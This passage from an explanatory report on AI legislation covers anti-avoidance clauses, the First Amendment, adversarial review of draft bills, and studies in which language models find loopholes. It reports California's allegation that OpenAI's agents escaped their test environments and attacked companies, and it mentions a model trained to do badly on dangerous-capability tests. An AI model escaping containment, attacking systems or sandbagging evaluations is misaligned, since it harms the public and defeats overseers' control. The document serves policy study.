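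The EU moved the burden in this way for industrial chemicals. Under the REACH regulation, in force since 2007, a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with safety data before selling it. The regulation's term for this is "no data, no market". Larger volumes require more data. By the last deadline for existing chemicals, in May 2018, companies had registered more than 21,000 substances, far more than the EPA had ordered companies to test under the old American law. The comparison isn't exact, because a registration can rely on existing studies, but REACH clearly produced much more information.

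In 2018 the European Chemicals Agency found important safety information missing from roughly three-quarters of the files it finished checking. It had picked many of those files because they looked weak, so the share across all files was lower. But German government scientists screened files for the chemicals sold in the largest volumes and found about a third deficient.

Some gaps had a legitimate explanation. REACH tells companies to avoid unnecessary tests on animals, so a company can offer data on a similar chemical instead, and people can disagree about which chemicals count as similar. The process also made gaps easy to leave. A company got its registration once the file was complete, and for years software did most of that check by looking for an entry in each required field. After registration, most of the burden shifted back to the agency, which had to find what was missing, demand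 it and wait while the chemical stayed on sale. The EU has since raised the minimum share of files that the agency must check from 5% to 20%.

The same thing could happen to a law that makes developers file evidence before they release a model. A filing should therefore lapse if it turns out to be empty. A made-up clause might read:

> If a filing lacks a required test result, the agency may give the developer 30 days to supply it. A developer that misses the deadline must stop offering the model until it supplies the result.

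The penalty would be severe for a clerical mistake, so the clause should cover only missing results. An expert at the agency would still need to settle disagreements about what the results mean.

### Anti-avoidance clauses

Reversing the burden of proof doesn't help against a firm that structures its business so that no duty applies. Article 13 of the EU's Digital Markets Act forbids companies from splitting up their services to stay below the act's thresholds. It also forbids gatekeepers from undermining their duties by contractual, commercial or technical means, or through interface design. If a gatekeeper tries, the European Commission can specify what it must do instead.

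Apple's terms for rival app stores are an example of this conduct. The act obliged Apple to allow these stores on the iPhone, and Apple did so in 2024. But developers who accepted the new terms had to pay €0.50 for each first yearly installation of an app beyond one million, wherever the user got it. A free app with three million users could cost its developer €1 million a year. Apple argued that the fee paid for its technology, which is a legitimate thing to charge for. The Commission said it would examine whether the terms defeated the purpose of the duty, and opened a formal investigation in June 2024. A year later, Apple said it would replace the fee with a commission on sales.

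That sequence is some evidence that the Commission's pressure worked, but not that Article 13 did. The first two fines under the act, against Apple and Meta in April 2025, were for breaches of specific duties.

Tax authorities have longer experience with this problem. In 2013 Britain adopted a general anti-abuse rule, which lets the tax authority, HMRC, cancel the tax benefit of an abusive scheme even if it fits the wording of every tax law. A scheme is abusive if nobody could reasonably regard it as a reasonable course of action. Before doing so, HMRC must ask an independent panel for its opinion, which courts must consider.

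In its first opinion, in 2017, the panel considered a company that had rewarded senior staff with gold bullion, which they sold for cash almost at once. Complicated promises to a trust were meant to ensure that nobody owed income tax. The panel found the arrangement unreasonable. Earlier governments had needed a new rule each time employers switched to paying staff in a different asset, from shares to commodities to fine wine.

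The panel has agreed with HMRC in nearly all its published opinions. HMRC's estimates of tax lost to avoidance also fell during the 2010s, but the general rule can't explain the whole fall, because Parliament brought in other measures in the same years, such as making users of some schemes pay disputed tax in advance.

The main objection to such clauses is that they make the law less certain. A company that has obeyed every word of a law may still lose, and it can't be sure beforehand whether it will. The British rule addresses this by making HMRC consult people outside the agency and by covering only extreme schemes, so less blatant avoidance escapes it.

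California's vetoed SB 1047 would have let courts look past a corporate structure that a group had set up to avoid liability. SB 53 has no comparable clause. A drafter could add something like this:

> If an arrangement leaves the danger of a model unchanged but removes a duty under this act, the duty applies as if the arrangement did not exist. This rule does not apply if the developer told the agency about the arrangement 60 days in advance and the agency did not object.

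The clause applies based on an arrangement's effect, because a company can always claim a commercial purpose. It would cover two subsidiaries that split one training run, and a contractor told never to send back a final finding. Advance notice lets an honest company find out whether the clause applies to it. But "leaves the danger unchanged" could catch ordinary business decisions, such as buying a finished model from someone else, so the clause would need narrower wording or a panel like the British one.

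### Broad duties that need no loophole

Since 1974, British employers have had a backstop duty to run their businesses so that other people aren't exposed to risks to their health or safety, "so far as is reasonably practicable". Once prosecutors prove that the risk existed, the employer must prove that it couldn't reasonably have done more.

This duty can be breached even if no one is hurt. London's Science Museum had let legionella bacteria grow in its cooling system, and the Court of Appeal held in 1993 that prosecutors had to show only a possible danger to the public, not that anyone had breathed the bacteria in. A legislature could word a duty for AI developers the same way. No American frontier AI law does so now that New York has dropped its ban on unreasonably risky releases.

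### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, four months after Hugging Face disclosed the July attack. The complaint's caption cites the state's unfair-competition law, which bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, and an 1872 section of the Civil Code on stopping public nuisances.

The state accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape, without the usual safeguards or proper oversight. It alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and misled the public by promising secure test environments and constant monitoring. It also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. The nuisance claim is that OpenAI's experiments endanger anyone with an internet-connected computer and leave them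 to pay for their own protection.

The state wants an injunction, civil penalties and an order to end the nuisance. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the risky practices, according to Boone. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports since the attack, and would keep working with the Attorney General.

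Neither the caption nor the complaint's opening paragraphs mention SB 53. The state could still rely on the act, because California's courts let it treat a breach of another statute as an "unlawful" business practice. The allegation about internal policies also resembles SB 53's duty to follow a published framework. But the unfair-competition law also bans unfair and fraudulent practices, so the state can sue without showing that OpenAI broke SB 53.

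This let the Attorney General challenge the testing itself, even though SB 53 contains no duty to test models safely. The investigation also produced facts that the reporting duty had not, including how often OpenAI had lost control of its agents.

Enforcing broad laws is still slow. The Attorney General's office served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and filed the suit less than seven weeks later. That is quick for an investigation of this size, but the attack was long over and a trial could be years away. In 2000, local governments in California sued lead paint makers for nuisance. They won $1.15 billion at trial, but an appeals court reduced the judgment in 2017, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

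The result is also hard to predict. Lead paint was in hundreds of thousands of homes, whereas OpenAI can argue that its models attacked particular companies, not the public. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court rejected a nuisance claim over opioid marketing, overturning a $465 million award. California's courts seem more receptive. In January 2026 an appeals court declined to intervene early to stop a nuisance claim against PepsiCo over a lawful, widely used product, according to *People of the State of California v. PepsiCo, Inc* by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which had urged the court to reject the claim.

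The possible penalties are just as uncertain. The unfair-competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, far below SB 53's $1 million, but courts can find many violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 misleading communications. OpenAI's total could be enormous if a judge treated every reader of its safety promises as a separate violation, or trivial if the judge counted only the promises themselves.

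OpenAI can fairly complain about that unpredictability, even though the duty not to mislead customers is old. A developer can learn from the unfair-competition law that it must not deceive people about its safeguards, but not how strong a test environment has to be. Other states are bringing similar suits over different harms. The Florida Attorney General's Office, for example, also relies on consumer-protection and nuisance law, and wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Several courts may end up giving their own views of what developers owe the public.

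A legislature could keep the duty broad but let courts act sooner. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky*, reports that Anthropic told California's governor in October that the state should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk. A judge would then hear both sides and decide before release rather than after an attack. The judge would need evidence about an unreleased model, so the power would depend on the state having access to test results and staff who understood them.

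### Constitutional limits on disclosure duties

Clear wording can't save a disclosure duty that the Constitution forbids. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people and companies speak as well as its power to silence them. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that a court may apply:

| Test | When courts use it | What the state must show | Usual result |
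| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict scrutiny | By default, for laws that dictate what someone must say | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law | The law fails |
| Intermediate scrutiny | For commercial speech | A substantial interest that the law directly advances, with no more burden than necessary | The law can survive |
| *Zauderer* review, after a 1985 case | For factual, uncontroversial commercial disclosures | A reasonable link to a substantial interest, without undue burden | The law survives |

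xAI challenged AB 2013 on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argued that the law compelled speech, took its trade secrets without compensation and was too vague. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people compare AI products. But he doubted that *Zauderer* extended this far beyond misleading advertising, so he applied intermediate scrutiny. xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning on free speech, he wrote, but had not shown that it was likely to.

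The vagueness argument did worse. xAI objected that the law didn't define "dataset", but *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (PPC Land, 2026) reports that xAI had used the word throughout its own complaint without difficulty. The judge also didn't accept that a list of required topics is vague merely because it isn't exhaustive. He left open whether the law covers systems that a developer licenses from someone else, since xAI hadn't claimed to use any.

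xAI appealed. It argues that California's only interest is "consumer curiosity", which isn't enough to justify the law, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). California replies that the summaries help people judge where a system's biases and limits come from. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November, and one judge asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. Developers must still publish summaries in the meantime. The appeal concerns only the temporary order, so even a ruling for California would leave the main questions open.

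SB 53 may be harder to defend than AB 2013 because it requires more than facts about a product. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they dealt with hate speech and misinformation, although it suggested that a state could make them disclose policies they already had. It also blocked a law that made online services assess the risks their products posed to children, because businesses had to "opine on" harmful content. A developer could argue that a framework on catastrophic risk likewise forces it to give opinions on a disputed subject. California could answer that the framework concerns risks from the developer's own product, not from other people's speech, and that most large developers had already published such policies. SB 53 also permits redactions, which Sokhansanj describes as a safety valve against trade-secret claims.

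Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgements, to connect disclosures to a product, and not to make companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue. By that standard, "publish the test's name, the score and the number of attempts" is legally safer than "explain whether the model is dangerous". The explanation matters more for safety, so a drafter may want to require it in a confidential filing. That wouldn't remove the legal risk entirely, since the social media law also required reports to the state. A duty to run a test, or to secure a model against theft, mainly regulates what a company does and should raise fewer free-speech problems. Disclosure duties may be easier to attack in an American court, although legislators chose them partly because they seemed more modest.

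## Testing a draft before it becomes law

Courts and agencies usually decide what a clause means only after a company has acted on a convenient reading of it. A legislature can find many of those readings sooner by asking people to look for them before the bill passes. This resembles red teaming in computer security, in which a company pays people to break into its systems before criminals do.

### A procedure for adversarial review

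1. List every word on which coverage or compliance depends.
2. For each word, write down the cheapest reading that a competent lawyer could defend.
3. Invent fact patterns, which are short accounts of something a company did. Some should fall just inside the conduct the law is meant to reach and some just outside. Record the intended answer to each.
4. Give the clause and the fact patterns, but not the intended answers, to people who had no part in the drafting. Each of them decides alone whether the company broke the clause.
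5. Count how often the readers disagree with each other, and how often they disagree with the intended answer.
6. Redraft, then repeat the test with the old fact patterns and some new ones.

The readers should include an engineer who would have to comply with the clause, a lawyer who would have to enforce it, and a lawyer who has worked for the industry. The drafters are poor test readers because they remember what they meant.

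Step 5 needs both counts because ten readers can agree on an answer the legislature didn't want. The new fact patterns in step 6 stop drafters from fitting the text to a handful of cases they already know. If the drafters can't agree on the intended answers in step 3, they have a policy disagreement that better wording won't settle.

### Three ways out of the EU AI Act

Yew and colleagues applied this adversarial approach to the EU's AI Act. They sort avoision into three tiers, depending on whether a firm escapes the act entirely, uses an exemption, or moves into a category with lighter duties.

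| Tier | Example | Recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | A firm runs its AI outside the EU, where an employee reads the output and makes a decision that affects people in Europe | State that the act still applies when a firm adds a layer of people or ordinary software |
| Exemptions | A firm releases a model as open source, although hardly anyone else can afford to run it | Use technical standards to specify what a firm must release to qualify |
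| Categories | A developer trains its model to do badly on the tests that would put it in a higher-risk group | Have outsiders assess risk, and set standards for choosing tests and counting compute |

Most of the paper's examples are predictions. The paper appeared in 2025, when there was little record of firms avoiding the act, so it relied partly on older cases from other fields. For example, when the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, some seed producers used radiation and chemicals to get similar plants that the rules didn't cover. Courts may also reject some of the predicted arguments. Relying on the employee outside Europe might not help the firm much, because the act's introductory text says the act should cover output intended for use in the EU.

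Reviewers can write fact patterns using the criteria the paper used to choose its examples. Each example had to comply with the letter of the law, defeat its purpose, and save the firm money or benefit it in some other way. A reviewer can work through the three tiers for each clause and discard any scheme that no sensible company would bother with.

### Using language models to find loopholes

Expert review is slow. Tax lawyers spent at least nine hours per scheme constructing and verifying Shelter Check, a dataset of 36 known American tax schemes. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) used it in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* to test whether language models could do some of this work. They gave two models the relevant law, a taxpayer's circumstances and a goal, and asked for a scheme. An expert judged 18 of the 72 answers fully workable, and one of them appeared to be new.

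Models were worse at rejecting schemes that don't work. The researchers changed one step in each known scheme so that it would clearly fail, but Claude Sonnet 4 rated 20 of the 36 viable. A legislature that relied on such a model would get many false alarms. All the models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and today's are much stronger, so the success rates are probably out of date. The tests can't show whether newer models still accept too many unworkable schemes.

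The researchers also asked whether each legal analysis was correct and, separately, whether it was viable even if incorrect. Reviewers of a bill should ask both questions, because if a reading seems good enough to avoid a penalty, a firm may act on it even though it would probably lose in court.

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether models would find loopholes without being told to look. They built 32 simulations from real rules, such as those on airline tickets and drug patents, and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. They then trained a model by rewarding plans that scored well under the old rules. On average, it rediscovered 61% of the loopholes. The untrained model found 54% when the researchers collected many of its plans, so a legislature could get most of the benefit without the training. The model's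 original training data may have described these loopholes, which would make the task easier than finding gaps in a new bill.

Closing the loopholes was harder, because the amendments that models wrote often blocked the wording of a scheme but left its mechanism intact, and the trained model then found another version. When Liu and colleagues asked the trained model to criticise its own plans, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes. A different reviewer should therefore judge the plans, and a human expert in the field should check them.

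Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles (2025), in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, translated tax rules into computer code and let simulated taxpayers search for profitable combinations. This method suits rates and thresholds, but translating the rules takes a lot of work, and a word like "appropriate" is hard to express in code.

Companies can use all these tools too, as soon as a bill is public. Blair-Stanek and colleagues published only five of their 36 schemes, partly for this reason.

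### Using language models as readers

He and colleagues used models for the classifying step. They took 56 principles written to guide Anthropic's Claude models, such as "minimize long-term risks for humanity", and asked five other models whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the 56 principles, at least one model's answer differed from the rest in more than half of the conversations.

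The paper measures disagreement by entropy. If a share p of the readers answer yes and the rest answer no, entropy is:

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the readers split evenly. Five readers who split four to one score 0.72.

He and colleagues then had a model rewrite five principles that caused a lot of disagreement. They scored the new versions with one model that read each principle in twelve ways, based on methods judges use to interpret statutes. Average entropy on 5,000 conversations fell from between 0.27 and 0.41 to below 0.1 for all five. But one original principle required replies to "discourage and oppose" torture, and its replacement only forbids replies that "promote or condone" it. A reply that ignores the subject satisfies the new version but arguably not the old one, a difference that a company's lawyer would quickly notice. Most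 of the people who compared the selected rewrites with the originals saw no substantial change in meaning.

There are other reasons for caution in applying this method to statutes. The models read each principle without the definitions, earlier cases and official guidance that accompany a law. They judged short replies, whereas a court may have to establish what a company did over several years. They also had no money at stake. He et al. acknowledge that more consistent readings aren't necessarily the ones the rule's author intended.

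They also found that telling the five models how to interpret a principle usually reduced disagreement, though the effect varied. A drafter could test a clause with and without an instruction to construe it liberally, like the one in SB 53.

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated readers with real ones. The researchers wrote 20 versions of a university speech policy and had 30 Americans apply each version to 20 real campus controversies. Each participant received $6 for judging two versions, so the readers cost about $90 per version. The researchers also had a language model play 30 different readers. Ranking the policies from clearest to most ambiguous, the simulated and real readers' results had a correlation of 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match. Simulated readers may therefore help sort early drafts, but they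 can't replace people.

Asking a model to rate a policy's ambiguity worked much worse. In a test with policies that sounded decisive but divided readers, the ratings ranked them in nearly the reverse of the correct order. Reviewers should therefore ask models how a clause applies to specific fact patterns, rather than whether it seems clear.

Models can also disagree for reasons unrelated to the clause. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) found that leading models of the time sometimes gave opposite answers when asked the same question twice. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) warns of the opposite danger, that a model settles on one meaning of a disputed word. If every simulated reader confidently says an ambulance isn't a "vehicle" under a park's ban on vehicles, the review will miss a real dispute.

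These studies mostly measure disagreement that researchers created, but *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?* (Hall and Paschal, 2026) used real disputes. A model graded 10,000 prediction-market contracts, which pay out if a stated event occurs, on ten kinds of unclear wording. When a disputed contract was paired with an undisputed one, the disputed one could be identified from the grades about three times in four. The strongest warning signs were a vague central question, doubt about which person or organisation counted, and no named source for settling the answer. Some events may be harder to write contracts about, and the method had not yet been tried on contracts whose outcome was still unknown.

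### Tests on real bills

A drafting error in Estonia let online casinos avoid about €2 million a month in tax. Tech Policy Press' *Governments Are Using AI to Draft Legislation* reports that an AI tool built by a member of the public flagged the problem. A tool now checks every draft bill submitted to the Estonian parliament for ambiguous wording and unintended effects, according to *From Slip-Up to Solution*. Officials say they have used it to correct other bills. Its maker calls it a rough beta and admits that some of its "high risk" warnings are "very pedantic". It checks only the bill's own text, so it can miss conflicts with existing law.

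A study of enacted Greek laws, *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026), used a model to check for vague terms, powers left to the executive, circular references and contradictions. The study gave the model only the first 15,000 characters of each law, which in a long act could leave out a definition that clarifies a vague term.

Using models to write bills has gone less well. The OECD's *AI-Generated Legislative Drafts Overwhelm US Congressional Lawyers* (2026) reports that correcting error-filled AI drafts takes congressional lawyers longer than starting from scratch. One reason to use models to check drafts before using them to write bills is that lawyers can discard a mistaken warning more easily than a bad bill.

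### A worked example

Suppose a legislature wants large developers to check frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, before anyone puts the models to real use. It doesn't want to delay harmless releases. Its first draft is:

> A developer should conduct appropriate testing before deploying a significantly more capable model.

| Words | Cheapest defensible reading |
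| --- | --- |
| "A developer" | Only the company that first trained the model |
| "should" | A recommendation |
| "appropriate" | Whatever the developer thinks is suitable |
| "testing" | Any test at all, including a maths exam |
| "deploying" | Release to customers, so employees can use an untested model |
| "significantly more capable" | Much better than the previous version, so a series of small improvements never counts |

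The clause is also silent about who judges the testing, what happens if the results are alarming, and what the penalty is.

The table below lists six fact patterns and, for each draft, how many of ten readers think the developer broke it. All the numbers are invented. Alder, the made-up company from earlier examples, is a large developer with a frontier model.

| Fact pattern | Intended answer | First draft | Second draft | Third draft |
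| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A. Alder sells a much stronger model without testing it | Breach | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| B. Alder tests the model only on maths, then sells it | Breach | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| C. Alder's engineers use an untested model for three months to write company software | Breach | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| D. Alder gives an existing model new tools and ten times longer to reason, without new tests | Breach | 2 | 1 | 10 |
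| E. Alder fixes a fault that made its model misspell names, without new tests | No breach | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| F. A university releases a small model that translates Latin far better than its last one, without testing it | No breach | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average disagreement | | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Answers that differ from the intended one | | 32 of 60 | 21 of 60 | 2 of 60 |

The disagreement score is a simplified version of the one Dong and colleagues use. If a share p of the readers say "breach", the score for that fact pattern is 4p(1 − p). Like entropy, it runs from 0 to 1. If three out of ten readers say "breach", the score is 4 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.84. The average score is useful only for comparing drafts tested on the same facts with similar readers.

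The first draft fails even in the simplest case. Because it says "should", half the readers think Alder did nothing unlawful in case A. Yet four readers would penalise the university, whose model is significantly more capable than its predecessor.

The second draft has a firm verb and a fixed list of tests:

> A large developer must run every test on the agency's list before it first makes a new frontier model available to a third party.

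Disagreement falls by three-quarters, but more than a third of the answers are still wrong. All ten readers agree that Alder may let its engineers use an untested model, because the engineers aren't third parties. Nine think that new tools don't make a new model. Reviewers who measured only disagreement would count this draft as a success, even though it leaves Alder clear ways to avoid testing.

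The third draft covers both cases:

> A large developer must run every test on the agency's list before anyone uses a frontier model for any purpose except developing or testing that model. If the developer then changes the model's weights, tools, safeguards or reasoning time, it must test the changed version in the same way. It need not retest if the change only corrects a fault, but it must report the correction to the agency within seven days.

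One reader still thinks the engineers in C were "testing" the model by using it. Another thinks fixing the spelling fault in E gave the model a new ability.

This version is much clearer, but it has 73 words instead of 13, and it relies on definitions of "large developer" and "frontier model" elsewhere in the act. It is also more rigid. The developer doesn't have to look for dangers that aren't on the list, and a smaller company with an equally dangerous model has no duty. The agency needs experts to keep the list current.

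Harmless changes become slower too. If the full set of tests takes a week and Alder makes twelve changes a year, it will spend twelve weeks testing, even if most changes add no danger. Alder would have to rerun the tests even to add a safeguard. The drafter could require new tests only when a change "weakens" a safeguard, but that would start a new argument about what counts as weakening one.

Trying the drafts on new scenarios would reveal more problems. Suppose Alder's model keeps failing to write working attack code, and Alder calls this a fault and corrects it. The third draft arguably lets Alder skip the tests. A fourth draft might limit the exception to corrections that don't improve the model's score on any listed test, but Alder would have to run the tests to know whether a correction qualified. Alder could also run every test, get alarming results and release the model anyway, because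 none of the drafts requires a safe result.

Clearer wording might also lose a bill some votes. Dong and colleagues found no sign that vaguer statements won broader support in four online consultations in Taiwan and Austria. But members of the public voting on short statements may behave differently from legislators negotiating a bill.

### Warning signs after enactment

Some weaknesses appear only once companies have money at stake. Officials can watch for signs that a clause is failing, but each sign also has innocent explanations.

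| Sign | What may be wrong | Other explanations | How to check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody files a report | The trigger is too narrow, or firms avoid making the finding that starts the duty | Nothing reportable happened; firms don't know about the law | Compare with incidents known from the press, customers or other regulators |
| Firms cluster just below a threshold | Firms are limiting or dividing their work to avoid the duty | Budgets or hardware happen to favour that size | Look at the same firms before the law, and at places where it doesn't apply |
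| Many firms claim the same exemption in the same words | The exemption is too wide, or one firm's successful argument has spread | They share a law firm, copied an official template, or really do make similar products | Ask a random sample for the evidence behind the claim |
| Developers release many small updates and no "substantial" ones | They are dividing large changes into steps | Development has become more gradual | Compare the current model with the last version that had a report |

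Missing filings are the hardest sign to interpret, as with New York City's missing hiring notices. Officials can make them more informative by requiring every covered developer to file a short yearly statement, even if it has nothing to report, so that failing to file breaks a simple duty.

Clusters of firms just below a threshold are easy to see among thousands of banks but not among five AI developers. If two of the five stop training just below 10^26 operations, that could easily be a coincidence. Officials would learn more by asking each company why it stopped and reading the planning documents it wrote at the time.

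The signs may return after lawmakers fix a clause. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) simulates firms that learn from experience and copy competitors, and treats regulation as a cycle in which firms start searching for loopholes again after each correction. A simulation can show that this is possible but not how often it happens. The possibility is still a reason to repeat the checks after every amendment.

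Most of the checks need a record of what companies did before the law applied. New York and Illinois have until 1 January 2027 to record how often each developer releases a model, how large its updates are and how many people use its previews. After that date, any pattern they find could be a response to the law or a practice that predates it.
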